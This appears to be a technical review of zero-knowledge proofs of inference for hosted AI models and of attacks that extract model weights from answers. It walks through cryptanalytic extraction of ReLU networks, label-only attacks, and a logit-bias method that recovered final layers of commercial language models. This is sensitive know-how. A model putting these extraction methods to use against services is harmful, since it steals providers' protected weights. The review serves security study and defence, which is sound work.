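# Protecting a model's weights from a querying party when each answer comes with a cryptographic proof

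## Background: a model service that proves its answers

Most people who use a large AI model never hold a copy of it. A company runs the model on its own machines and answers questions sent over the internet. The company keeps the model's weights secret because they are its main asset. Weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine every answer. Because customers can't see them, they have no direct way to check that an answer came from the advertised model. A *proof of inference* is a piece of data, sent with the answer, that lets the customer verify by calculation that one particular fixed model produced that answer, without seeing the weights or repeating the work.

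The provider holds the secret weights, answers queries and makes proofs, and the client sends queries and checks proofs. Because the provider computes each proof from the weights, each proof could in principle reveal some of them. A client may be honest, or may be attempting *model extraction*, which means using queries and responses to build a copy of the model or recover its weights. Answers help with extraction even without proofs, so anyone judging the risk has to separate how much the answers reveal by themselves from how much the proofs add.

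A provider holds secret weights θ and answers a client's query x with y = f_θ(x), where f_θ is the function that the model computes with those weights. Before the service opens, the provider publishes a *commitment* c, a short value that fixes θ without including it. The provider then sends each answer as a pair (y, π), where π is the proof. The client runs a public checking procedure on c, x, y and π, and accepts or rejects the answer. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes this protocol, with different letters, as the standard one in zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML).

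### What clients and providers want

Clients want proofs because a provider can save money by running something cheaper than the model it sells. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving the answers of commercial language-model services, lists the usual ways to do this: using a smaller or older model under heavy load, rounding weights to fewer bits, skipping layers, truncating the context, reducing the reasoning budget, or reusing a stored answer to a similar earlier request. If the provider does this on only a small share of requests, clients cannot detect it from the text alone. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats the same threat statistically, with an endpoint that randomly substitutes another model with some probability. Substitution at a low probability is both the hardest to detect and the most plausible commercially, since most responses are still genuine.

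These are threat models, not documented frauds. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) provides the nearest measurement, comparing hosting companies that serve the same named model at different numerical precision. Its test scored 1.00 at distinguishing 16-bit from 8-bit versions of Qwen3-235B, but only 0.67 at distinguishing 4-bit from 8-bit versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The hosts had declared their precision, so there was no deception. Still, services offering the same named model can behave measurably differently, and statistical tests do not always distinguish them.

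Auditors also worry that a developer can report excellent benchmark results for a private model and then serve a different one. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed attaching the same weight fingerprint to the benchmark results and to later answers, so that a user can match the two. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same case for outside evaluators, whose findings no longer apply once someone modifies the model.

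Publishing θ would settle all of this, because anyone could rerun the query. Providers refuse for commercial reasons. Sanjaya and colleagues call weights trade secrets and cite a training cost of $40 million for GPT-4. In *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) say two pressures drive the field, the provider's interest in its intellectual property and the client's need for assurance.

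### From a neural network to a circuit

Proof systems work on equations over a *finite field*, not directly on a neural network. Here, a finite field means the integers from 0 to p − 1, for a prime p, with addition and multiplication modulo p. A set of such equations, connected so that the output of one is an input of the next, is an *arithmetic circuit*. A network with a single neuron is enough to show the few steps that turn a model into a circuit.

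Suppose the model has two weights, θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = −2. It computes the sum s = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and then applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. On the query (5, 4) the sum is 15 − 8 = 7, so the answer is 7. The circuit consists of four conditions:

- s = θ₁·x₁ + θ₂·x₂
- b·(1 − b) = 0
- y = b·s
- (2b − 1)·s appears in a public table holding 0, 1, 2, …, B

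The provider supplies the extra value b, which the second condition forces to be 0 or 1. If b = 1, the table condition forces s to be non-negative, and the answer is s. If b = 0, the table condition forces s to be zero or negative, and the answer is 0. The table is needed because a finite field has no negative numbers. In the field, −2 is p − 2, and the arithmetic alone can't distinguish a small negative number from a large positive one. Keeping B below p/2 ensures that no value can pass as both positive and negative.

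Larger networks work the same way. Matrix multiplications become equations of the first kind, and functions that field arithmetic cannot express become table lookups. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables of 65,536 entries for softmax and similar functions. The designer also has to keep every intermediate value small enough that it never wraps around the prime. Otherwise, an equation could hold modulo p but fail for ordinary integers, and a dishonest provider could prove a wrong answer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime near 2³¹, while a single sum inside a transformer can reach 2²⁹ or 2³⁰.

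These proofs assume whole-number arithmetic, but production models use floating-point arithmetic, whose results change with the order of additions and the batch size. Most systems therefore prove an integer version of the model, and the provider has to serve that version. Rounding makes it somewhat less faithful to the original. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. Song instead checks samples of the native floating-point computation against error tolerances.

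Each value in the circuit is either public or secret. The client knows x, y, c and the equations. The remaining values form the *witness*, which consists of the weights, the randomness used in the commitment, and the *execution trace*. The trace is the list of all intermediate values computed while the model answers one query. In the toy model, the trace is just s and b. Solberg counts about 6 × 10¹¹ trace values for one sequence of 16,384 tokens (word fragments) through Qwen2.5-32B.

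The toy model also shows that keeping the witness secret is not enough to protect the weights. A client who knows that (5, 4) gives 7 has one equation in two unknowns. If the client then asks (1, 0) and receives 3, they can solve for both weights with simple algebra, without using any proof.

### What the commitment and the proof guarantee

A commitment to the weights θ has the form c = Com(θ; r), where r is fresh randomness that the provider keeps. It is *binding* if no efficient provider can find different weights that, with any randomness, yield the same c. It is *hiding* if no efficient client can tell a commitment to θ from a commitment to any other weights of the same size. Binding protects the client and hiding protects the provider. A plain hash of the weights is binding but not hiding, since anyone with a guess at θ can hash the guess and compare.

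The statement to be proved is then "I know weights θ and randomness r such that c = Com(θ; r) and y = f_θ(x)." Peng and colleagues describe the proof system as three algorithms. Key generation takes the circuit and outputs a public proving key and a public verification key. The proving algorithm takes the proving key, the public values and the witness, and outputs a proof π. The verification algorithm takes the verification key, the public values and π, but never the witness, and outputs accept or reject. A proof is *succinct* if it is much shorter, and faster to check, than the computation it attests to.

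*Completeness* means that an honest provider's proof passes. *Soundness* means that nobody can prove a false statement, except with negligible probability. For a 32-layer model with standard security settings, Wang bounds that probability at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ by adding the errors of the layer proofs.

A model service needs a stronger property, *knowledge soundness*, which means that whoever produces an accepted proof must possess a witness. Since c is far shorter than θ, an enormous number of different weight sets may share the same c, and one of them may well give the wrong answer y on x. The claim that such weights exist could then be true even though y is wrong. Binding ensures that the provider can know only one of those sets, and knowledge soundness ensures that the proof concerns the set it knows. Cryptographers formalise "possess" with a procedure that recovers the witness by running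 and rewinding the provider's program. An ordinary client, who receives only finished proofs, cannot do this.

*Zero-knowledge* is the property that protects θ. The provider computes the proof π from the witness, while an efficient algorithm S, the *simulator*, receives only the public values (c, x, y) and outputs an imitation π̃. The system is zero-knowledge with error δ if, for every true statement, no efficient test can tell π from π̃ with an advantage greater than δ. Since S never has the weights, π̃ holds no information about them beyond what (c, x, y) already carries, and π is indistinguishable from π̃ up to the error δ.

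S can produce convincing proofs without a witness, but a cheating provider cannot use S to do the same, because S relies on a power that no real provider has. In many systems, the prover must fix some values and then answer a random challenge about them, which comes from a hash function. In the analysis, S may choose the challenge first, prepare values that fit it, and set the hash function's output to match. A provider working with a real hash function cannot choose its outputs. In other systems, S instead has a secret trapdoor to the public keys, which a real provider lacks because honest key generation destroys it.

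### From one proof to many queries

A client attempting extraction will send thousands or millions of queries, and the definition above covers a single proof. A standard technique, the hybrid argument, extends it. Let the client send q queries, each chosen in the light of everything received so far. Its view of the exchange is the commitment c together with all the triples (xᵢ, yᵢ, πᵢ). Now define a sequence of views:

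- V₀ is the real view, in which the provider computed every proof from the weights.
- Vᵢ is the view in which the simulator produced the first i proofs and the provider produced the rest.
- V_q is the view in which the simulator produced every proof.

Neighbouring views Vᵢ₋₁ and Vᵢ differ in the i-th proof and nothing else. Suppose some efficient test D could tell these two apart with an advantage above δ. Then someone could use D to attack a single proof. They would take a proof of unknown origin and place it in position i. They would fill the earlier positions with simulated proofs and the later ones with honest proofs, which they can make because the definition allows for tests that know θ. Running D on the result would reveal where the proof in position i came from, again with an advantage above δ, and zero-knowledge rules that out. Hence

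|Pr[D(Vᵢ₋₁) = 1] − Pr[D(Vᵢ) = 1]| ≤ δ for every i.

Adding up the q steps gives

|Pr[D(V₀) = 1] − Pr[D(V_q) = 1]| ≤ q·δ.

The last view, V_q, can be computed from c and the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) alone. Suppose an attack recovers the weights, to whatever accuracy, with probability P from answers and proofs together. A second attacker, who receives answers without proofs, can run the simulator on each pair, feed the simulated proofs to the first attack, and succeed with probability at least P − qδ, so the proofs add at most qδ to the probability of success. In this precise sense, a zero-knowledge proof reveals "nothing beyond input-output behaviour". If c is hiding, then once every proof is simulated, c can also be replaced with a commitment to all-zero weights, which changes the success probability by at most the hiding error.

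With δ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a billion queries (about 2³⁰), the total error is about 2⁻⁷⁰, which no attacker can exploit. With δ = 2⁻⁴⁰ it would be about one in a thousand, so the error of a single proof must be small enough for all the queries the service will answer over its lifetime. Systems that split each answer into several proofs accumulate error faster. Wang proves every layer separately and composes one simulator per layer, so the total error grows with the number of queries times the number of layers. Wang's argument also assumes that the client cannot predict the intermediate activations, because hashes derived from them appear in the proof.

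The argument also requires that every proof use fresh randomness, and that the guarantee for a single proof still hold when many proofs refer to the same keys and the same c. The second condition can fail in practice because, in many designs, each proof opens a few masked positions of the commitment to θ, and a fixed supply of masking eventually runs out. Sanjaya and colleagues count the openings in advance and size the mask accordingly. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic published on 2 November 2026, instead has a hard limit. According to Solberg, its commitment serves at most 688,127 batches of proofs, after which the provider has to commit again. Song designed the commitment in FlashProve-Next, an independent project, to have no such limit.

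### What zero-knowledge leaves in the open

Zero-knowledge does not hide anything the simulator S receives as input, since those inputs are assumed to be public. They include the queries and the answers, so zero-knowledge also does not hide what an attacker can infer from them about the weights θ.

Both sides also need the circuit's equations to make and check a proof, and these equations follow the model's architecture: the number of layers, their widths, and the type of attention. Sanjaya and colleagues assume that the client knows the architecture. South and colleagues note that their system implicitly leaks the architecture's general form, and suggest that future work could obscure details such as the number of layers, but with larger proofs. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA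 escribió* (2026).

The definition also leaves out timing, because it covers the contents of the proof and not when the proof arrives. If some weights or activations make proving slower, a client who measures response times learns something that no simulator accounts for. Infobae reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and left it out of scope for the current version of FlashProve. Wang also excludes such side channels.

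Song's definition covers these leaks most fully. The simulator may receive what the service already returns (the response, token counts, cache hits), the commitment, a public profile of maximum sizes, the published refusal policy and a public log of outages. The definition protects depth, width and number formats. The size of a proof, its arrival time and its failure to appear therefore must not depend on secrets either. For example, suppose a provider serves a floating-point model but can prove only an integer version of it. On some queries the two disagree and no proof is possible, so whether a proof arrives is a bit that depends on hidden activations. Song shows that any such failure rate above zero lets a client distinguish models after enough queries. The present code does not yet meet all of these design requirements. Song lists the zero-knowledge simulator for the fastest version as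 an open problem and defers hiding one architecture among others to later work.

### Proving costs in 2026

Making a proof still takes far more work than computing the answer. Sanjaya and colleagues timed zkGPT, a proof system for the small language model GPT-2, on a 192-core machine. Computing the answer took 94.55 milliseconds and proving it took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. They cut the proving time by a factor of up to 6.84 by splitting the proof into parts that run in parallel. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports proving times of roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token across published systems.

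Proving the answers of large models became possible only recently. In May 2026, *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) still listed a proof in under 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model as the leading result, and judged that no method offered strong enough guarantees at the scale of large language models. By November, FlashProve was proving answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token.

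The table compares four systems. The zkLLM figures are measurements from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg and Song report their own figures.

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Zero-knowledge |
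|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388.3 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s | yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | about 110 tokens per second | 18.78 MB | 17 to 21 s | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s | no |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450.2 s | 8 MiB | about 10 ms | simulator open |

The systems in the table do not all prove the same thing. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the most likely next token after a window of up to 1,024 tokens, and the system does not check random sampling. Sable covers a whole reply, including the sampling, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal closed weights, and so recommends Sable, as built, for open-weight models. FlashProve-Next checks random samples of the computation, and at its default setting a provider could skip just under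 half of the work on every response and still pass.

The overhead of proving answers has fallen below 100 times ordinary serving. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve takes about 72 times the GPU time, rising to 94 times under the heaviest load, plus 39 minutes of preparation that covers roughly 16 million requests. Solberg reports an overhead of 41 to 50 times for Sable, or 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. South and colleagues had already pointed out that a provider can return the answer at once and send the proof later, so the client need not wait for the proof.

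No large vendor sells the service. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the May 2026 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and AWS Bedrock and found no proofs of inference at any of them. Ansari estimated that the technique needed five to ten more years of research, mainly because of proving overhead, but that estimate looks pessimistic given the November results. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a start-up called Attestable launched in August with $20 million in seed funding and early benchmarks on a single GPU. Infobae notes that Attestable has not published its code. UA.News reports in *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve.

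## What the answers alone reveal about the weights

Even when the proofs add nothing, the answers of a simple enough model reveal all of its weights. Take a linear model with three weights, which answers a query (x₁, x₂, x₃) with y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃. The provider keeps the weights (2, −1, 4) secret, and a client sends three queries:

- (1, 0, 1) returns 6, so θ₁ + θ₃ = 6
- (0, 1, 1) returns 3, so θ₂ + θ₃ = 3
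- (1, 1, 0) returns 1, so θ₁ + θ₂ = 1

Adding the equations gives 2(θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃) = 10, so the weights sum to 5. Subtracting each equation from that sum gives θ₂ = −1, θ₁ = 2 and θ₃ = 4. The client needs only the answers to recover the weights, so it would succeed even if every answer came with a perfect zero-knowledge proof (δ = 0).

For a linear model with d weights, the client writes d queries as the rows of a matrix X and the answers as a vector y. If the rows are linearly independent, the weights are θ = X⁻¹y. A constant term (a *bias*) takes one more query. Fewer queries are not enough. In the example above, any weights of the form (6 − t, 3 − t, t) fit the first two answers. If each answer in that example is off by at most η, each recovered weight is off by at most 1.5η. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) uses the linear model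 as the base case for an attack on deeper networks. A million queries would recover a linear model with a million weights, so size alone does not protect a linear model. Neural networks are harder to extract because they are not linear.

### Three goals of model extraction

How much a client needs from the answers depends on their goal, and many only want a copy that does the same job about as well. They collect answers to realistic queries and train a new network on them. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a substitute model and cites work that replicated performance similar to GPT-3.5's with minimal resources. The substitute's weights don't have to resemble the original's, so hiding θ doesn't prevent this kind of copying.

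Other clients want a copy that gives the same answers as the original, including its mistakes. This property is called *fidelity*, and similar accuracy does not guarantee it. Two classifiers that are each right on 900 of 1,000 images can disagree on as many as 200. Fidelity matters to someone who wants to find inputs that fool a spam filter, for example, because they can search for those inputs on the copy. Carlini and colleagues define it with two numbers. A copy g matches f to within ε, on all but a fraction ρ of the inputs in a set S, if

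Pr[|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − ρ for x drawn from S.

An attacker's most ambitious goal is to recover the weights themselves. Even a perfect attack can recover them only up to symmetries, because different weights can compute the same function. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the function if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Neither does multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c, since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). No number of queries can distinguish these versions, but any of them works equally well as a copy.

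### How the bends in a ReLU network reveal its weights

A ReLU network is *piecewise linear*, which means it behaves like a linear model as long as no neuron switches between active (positive input) and inactive (zero output). Its slope changes only where a neuron switches, and the change depends on that neuron's weights.

A network with two inputs and two neurons shows how a client can use this:

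f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 5)

The client moves along the line x₂ = 0. Near x₁ = 0, f rises by 1 for each unit of x₁ and by 1 for each unit of x₂, so its slopes are (1, 1). Near x₁ = 1 they are (7, −1). Between these points a neuron switches and changes the slopes by (6, −2), which is twice its weights (3, −1). The factor of 2 is the neuron's outgoing weight, which the client doesn't need to separate out because of the scaling symmetry. The client then finds the exact position of the bend, x₁ = 1/3, where the neuron's input is zero. So 6·(1/3) − 2·0 + b = 0, which gives a bias of b = −2, also twice the true value.

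The client still knows the neuron's weights only up to a sign. The slopes would change in the same way whether a neuron with weights (6, −2) turned on or a neuron with weights (−6, 2) and outgoing weight 1 turned off, removing its contribution to the slopes, provided the rest of the function makes up the difference. To find the sign, Carlini and colleagues change the neuron's input in each direction while holding the other neurons in the layer fixed. The output stays constant on the side where the neuron is inactive.

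To find the bends, the client compares the slopes at the two ends of a line segment. If they differ, the client halves the segment and repeats. After recovering the first layer, the client can compute its output for any query and treat the remaining layers as a smaller network that takes this output as its input. The bends from the smaller network's first layer are straight in the space of those inputs. The client continues in this way, layer by layer.

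Three things make deeper layers harder:

- The client cannot set a hidden layer's values directly, only through the inputs.
- On average, half the neurons in a layer are inactive at any given point. An inactive neuron's output is zero, so that point reveals nothing about the weights leading out of it, and the client has to merge partial results from many bends.
- Numerical errors grow. In the 2020 tests, an error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could stop recovery of the third. Carlini and colleagues added a refinement step that doubles the number of correct bits.

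Their largest target was a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 100,000 weights, trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The attack took about 3 million queries (2²¹·⁵), or roughly 30 per weight, and less than an hour. On every input in the allowed range, the copy's output was within 2⁻²⁵ of the original's.

### Deep networks with full scores

In the 2020 attack, finding the signs in general took work that grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced that step with a polynomial-time method and applied it to a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each, about 1.2 million weights. This looked like a large step towards realistic models.

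The 2023 advance was smaller than it looked. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the 2023 experiments assumed the attacker already knew every weight up to its sign. In practice, nobody could recover that much. When Foerster and colleagues ran the full procedure on a network with 16 neurons per layer, they recovered 6 of the fourth layer's 16 neurons after 36 hours on that layer, even though they started from perfect copies of the earlier layers.

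Liu and colleagues found two reasons the method fails. In deep layers, the client's equations often contain too little independent information to determine the weights, and the method then returns wrong ones. The client can also mistake bends from later layers for bends in the layer under attack. After correcting both problems, they recovered networks with eight hidden layers from queries alone, but with only eight neurons per layer. Recovering the MNIST network took about 300 million queries and less than two hours.

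They recovered 99.7% of the weights that can affect the output, but the copy was reliable on only about 75% of the input space because the rest depended on at least one missing weight. The input space in this test was a box extending 1,000 units in each direction from zero, far beyond the range of real images, so the 75% figure does not measure accuracy on digits. On a network with 16 neurons per layer, the complete attack stopped at the seventh layer.

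### Top scores and labels

All the attacks above used the network's raw output, but most services return less. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists five levels of detail, from least to most: the top label, the top label with its probability, the top m labels with their probabilities, all labels with their probabilities, and the raw output.

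Going from raw outputs to a few top probabilities protects surprisingly little. A classifier usually turns its raw scores z into probabilities p with the softmax function, which makes the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities equal to a difference of raw scores:

ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ

If output neurons i and j give the top two probabilities, 0.7 and 0.1, their raw scores differ by ln 7 ≈ 1.95. This difference is the raw output of a network whose last neuron has the weights of neuron i minus those of neuron j, so the client can apply an attack designed for raw outputs. Chen and colleagues did this for networks with PReLU, a variant of ReLU that lets a fraction of each negative value through, and found that the choice of m made no significant difference.

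*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) tested an attack on models that return rounded probabilities. Rounding to two or three decimal places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than retraining a model on labels alone.

A client who sees only labels, without scores, needs many more queries but can still find the bends. Two classes are separated by a *decision boundary*, where the top two scores are equal. The boundary is flat wherever the network is linear, and it bends where a neuron switches. A client can find a point on the boundary by binary search between two inputs with different labels, and then follow the boundary to a bend. On each side of the bend, they measure the boundary's direction with a separate search along every input coordinate. An MNIST image has 784 coordinates, so a single bend takes many queries. The client never learns the actual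 scores, because they could all be doubled without changing any label.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) turned this idea into an attack on networks with about 1,000 hidden neurons and claimed that the attack runs in polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo dispute this in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). The claim assumes that a client can find bends for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries, but some neurons almost never switch.

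They trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per layer and measured how often each neuron was active. The smallest switching probabilities shrank exponentially with depth. If a neuron is active with probability p, the share of the client's bends that come from it is roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), which is about 0.000002 for a neuron that is active on all but one input in a million. Leaving out a neuron that is nearly always inactive does no harm, since its output is nearly always zero, but a neuron that is nearly always active feeds every later layer, so leaving it out spoils the recovery of those layers.

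Ito and colleagues also proposed a remedy, *cross-layer extraction*. An always-active neuron is a linear function, so its effect merges with the next layer's weights, and the client can estimate the combined weights from that layer's bends. The resulting copy matches the original as long as the neuron stays active. When full scores are available, Liu and colleagues consider identifying such neurons unnecessary, because recovering the final layer accounts for their contribution. The objection therefore holds against the original running-time claim, but it does not rule out a useful copy.

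A second gap was that the 2024 work had tested its sign recovery on trained networks only with direct access to the network's internal state, which a real client lacks. The same researchers later added a complete attack from labels alone, but on an artificially constructed network. Ito, Miura and Todo's *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) closed this gap with a method that infers signs from bends the client has already collected, without further queries. They then recovered every neuron in trained networks from labels alone, except those active on 1% of inputs or fewer.

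The table compares complete attacks on MNIST networks. The first row is from Carlini and colleagues, the second from Liu and colleagues, and the last two from the 2026 work on labels.

| Client sees | Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Queries | Quality of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 1 × 128 | about 3 million | within 2⁻²⁵ on every allowed input |
| Raw output | 8 × 8 | about 300 million | no relevant weight missing on 75% of the input space |
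| Label only | 4 × 16 | about 5.3 billion | same label on 98.5% of random inputs |
| Label only | 6 × 16 | about 106 billion | same label on 99.9% of random inputs |

The networks differ in depth and width, so the table does not isolate the effect of the output. Still, the label-only attacks needed billions of queries for networks with fewer than 15,000 weights. At 1,000 queries per second, the attack in the last row would take more than three years. The agreement figures also need careful interpretation, because the test inputs were random noise rather than images of digits.

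All of these attacks assume that the client knows the architecture. Most proof systems reveal it, since the public circuit follows the architecture. Hiding it may not help much. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image. They inferred the layer types and sizes from the pattern of zeros and repeated values in the recovered weights, both with raw outputs and with labels alone. For one small network this step used about 215,000 queries, all of which the client needed to recover the weights anyway. They also credit *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) with speeding up label-only attacks on convolutional networks.

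### How much precision the attacks need

The attacks need more precise outputs than ordinary services usually provide. Carlini and colleagues assumed 64-bit arithmetic because their method compares outputs for nearly identical inputs. Production models typically compute with 16 bits or fewer. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a study of weight extraction from power measurements, concludes that the existing query attacks do not apply to its targets, larger convolutional networks running in 16-bit arithmetic.

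Low precision may be a weaker barrier than that suggests. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a student project at MIT, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja rounded a network's output to multiples of 2¹⁻ᴺ for various N. At N = 32, rounding changed the output by about one part in ten billion on average, yet the 2020 attack failed in all nine trials.

The students then designed an attack that takes much larger steps. A rounded output rises like a staircase, and counting the stairs over a long distance gives a good estimate of the slope, provided that no neuron switches along the way. Against networks with a single hidden layer of 10 or 20 neurons, the attack worked in all six trials at N = 20, in five at N = 18, in one at N = 16 and in none below that. Their test for success was loose and accepted copies with an average relative error of up to 50%.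 A preliminary trial on a network with two hidden layers succeeded even at N = 8, so the results don't establish N = 16 as a safe threshold.

Most proofs of inference cover an integer version of the model. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that integer arithmetic can itself expose weights. The attack targets systems that compute on encrypted or shared data, where numbers wrap around when they grow too large. Each wraparound causes a sudden jump in the output, and a client can use these jumps in the same way as the bends of a ReLU network. The attack recovered all the weights of networks with smooth activation functions, which have no bends, and it worked at much lower precision than earlier attacks required.

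A correctly designed proof circuit should not have this weakness, since its designer must prevent wraparound to keep the proofs sound. The result still matters to providers because Carlini and colleagues had expected smooth functions to block their attack. Zhang and colleagues note that other work in 2026 had already extended weight extraction to a broad class of smooth functions, though only at high precision and sometimes without recovering all the weights.

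The known methods for ReLU networks are also harder to apply to language models, because they all depend on inputs that the client can vary continuously. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, so the client cannot change it by a millionth to see how the output responds.

### The last layer of a production language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of commercial language models using only the outputs from the models' ordinary interfaces.

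The last step of a language model turns a hidden vector h, with a few thousand entries at most in the models they attacked, into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, of which there may be 50,000 or more. In most designs this step is a matrix multiplication, z = Wh. The score vectors have tens of thousands of entries, but every one of them is a combination of the columns of W. Suppose the hidden vector has k entries and the client collects n > k score vectors from varied prompts. Placing them side by side gives

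Z = WH,

where the columns of H are the unknown hidden vectors. The rank of Z, which is the number of linearly independent columns, is at most k and normally equals it. The client can compute the rank with standard linear algebra and so learns the width of the model. The same calculation yields W up to multiplication by an unknown invertible k × k matrix, since WH = (WG)(G⁻¹H) for every invertible G.

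The interfaces returned the log-probabilities of only a few top tokens, but they let the client add a bias to the score of any chosen token. The client could reconstruct the full score vector by raising different tokens into the top group one after another. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the final layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for less than $20, and confirmed hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that extracting its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000.

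OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. OpenAI stopped letting users combine token biases with log-probabilities, which the cheapest version of the attack depended on. In separate work the same year, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta used the same linear structure to estimate the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

The attack extracted only one layer of the model, but it still matters because it worked on commercial systems. It also shows that how much a client can learn depends heavily on what the service returns. A service that returns only sampled text reveals its probabilities slowly. To estimate a probability of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.01, a client must sample the same token position about 2,100 times. FlashProve's default proof covers only the most likely next token, which corresponds to the label-only setting. A provider that proved full score vectors would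 give the client the data this attack needs.

### What verified consistency adds for a copier

Requiring a proof with every answer can help someone copy the model even if the proofs leak nothing, because the provider may send different answers when it has to prove them. The simulation argument does not cover this possibility, since it compares two clients who receive the same answers, one with proofs and one without. The effect on copying follows from the definitions and the arithmetic of the attacks, not from experiments.

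Without proofs, a provider can secretly make small changes to its answers so that the model is harder to copy. A client who estimates a slope from two queries a distance s apart divides the difference between the answers by s. If the provider shifts each answer by up to η, the estimate can be wrong by up to 2η/s. With s = 10⁻⁵ and η = 10⁻⁶, the error can reach 0.2, which would ruin the recovery of most weights, while ordinary customers would never notice a change in the sixth decimal place. The provider can't make these changes if it must prove that each output is exactly f_θ(x).

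Proofs also rule out occasional substitution. If a provider answers 1% of queries with another model, a 40-step binary search has a one-in-three chance of including at least one of those answers, and one that differs from the true answer can send the search to the wrong place. The client could repeat each query and take the majority answer, but this requires several times as many queries and doesn't help if the provider always substitutes the same model on the same queries. When each answer comes with a valid proof against the same commitment c, the client knows that all the answers come from the same weights, even if the attack lasts for months and the provider would otherwise have updated the model.

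A client who tries to copy the model can test the copy more reliably when the original uses exact arithmetic. With floating-point arithmetic, a small mismatch between the copy's output and the original's may not mean the copy is wrong. An integer circuit has one correct output for each input, and the client knows its rounding rules, so any mismatch shows that the copy is wrong.

Proof that answers are exact helps a copier most in layer-by-layer weight recovery, where an early error spreads to every later layer. It helps less in training a substitute model, which can tolerate a few altered answers because training averages over many examples. FlashProve-Next checks only samples of the computation, so its proofs do not assure a copier that every answer is exact. If the provider was going to serve unaltered answers anyway, the copier gains certainty but no new data. A provider that wants to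 perturb its answers can still do so by declaring the noise and including it in the statement it proves.

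## How a short proof without zero-knowledge reveals the weights

Extracting a model from its answers takes a lot of work because each answer depends on many weights through many layers. A proof without zero-knowledge can give the client exact linear equations in the weights, which are much easier to use. Providers may overlook this danger because the proofs are much smaller than the model.

In *Chosen-Instance Attack* (December 2024), Nicolas Mohnblatt, a researcher at Bain Capital Crypto, argued against the common belief that a succinct proof is too short to leak the witness. The belief is partly right for a single proof, which can't contain more than a tiny part of the weights: Llama-2-7B's weights take up about 14 GB at 16 bits each, while a zkLLM proof for that model takes up 183 kB. But 77,000 proofs of that length have room for all the weights. zkLLM's proofs don't leak in this way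 because they are zero-knowledge, not because they are short. If a client suspects that the provider is running a particular model, even one leaky proof can be enough to check that guess.

### Weights as values of a polynomial

Most proof systems encode the witness in polynomials. To encode n weights θ₁, …, θₙ, the provider takes n distinct points h₁, …, hₙ in the finite field. These points form the *encoding domain* H. Exactly one polynomial w of degree below n satisfies w(hᵢ) = θᵢ for every i, and the provider commits to w.

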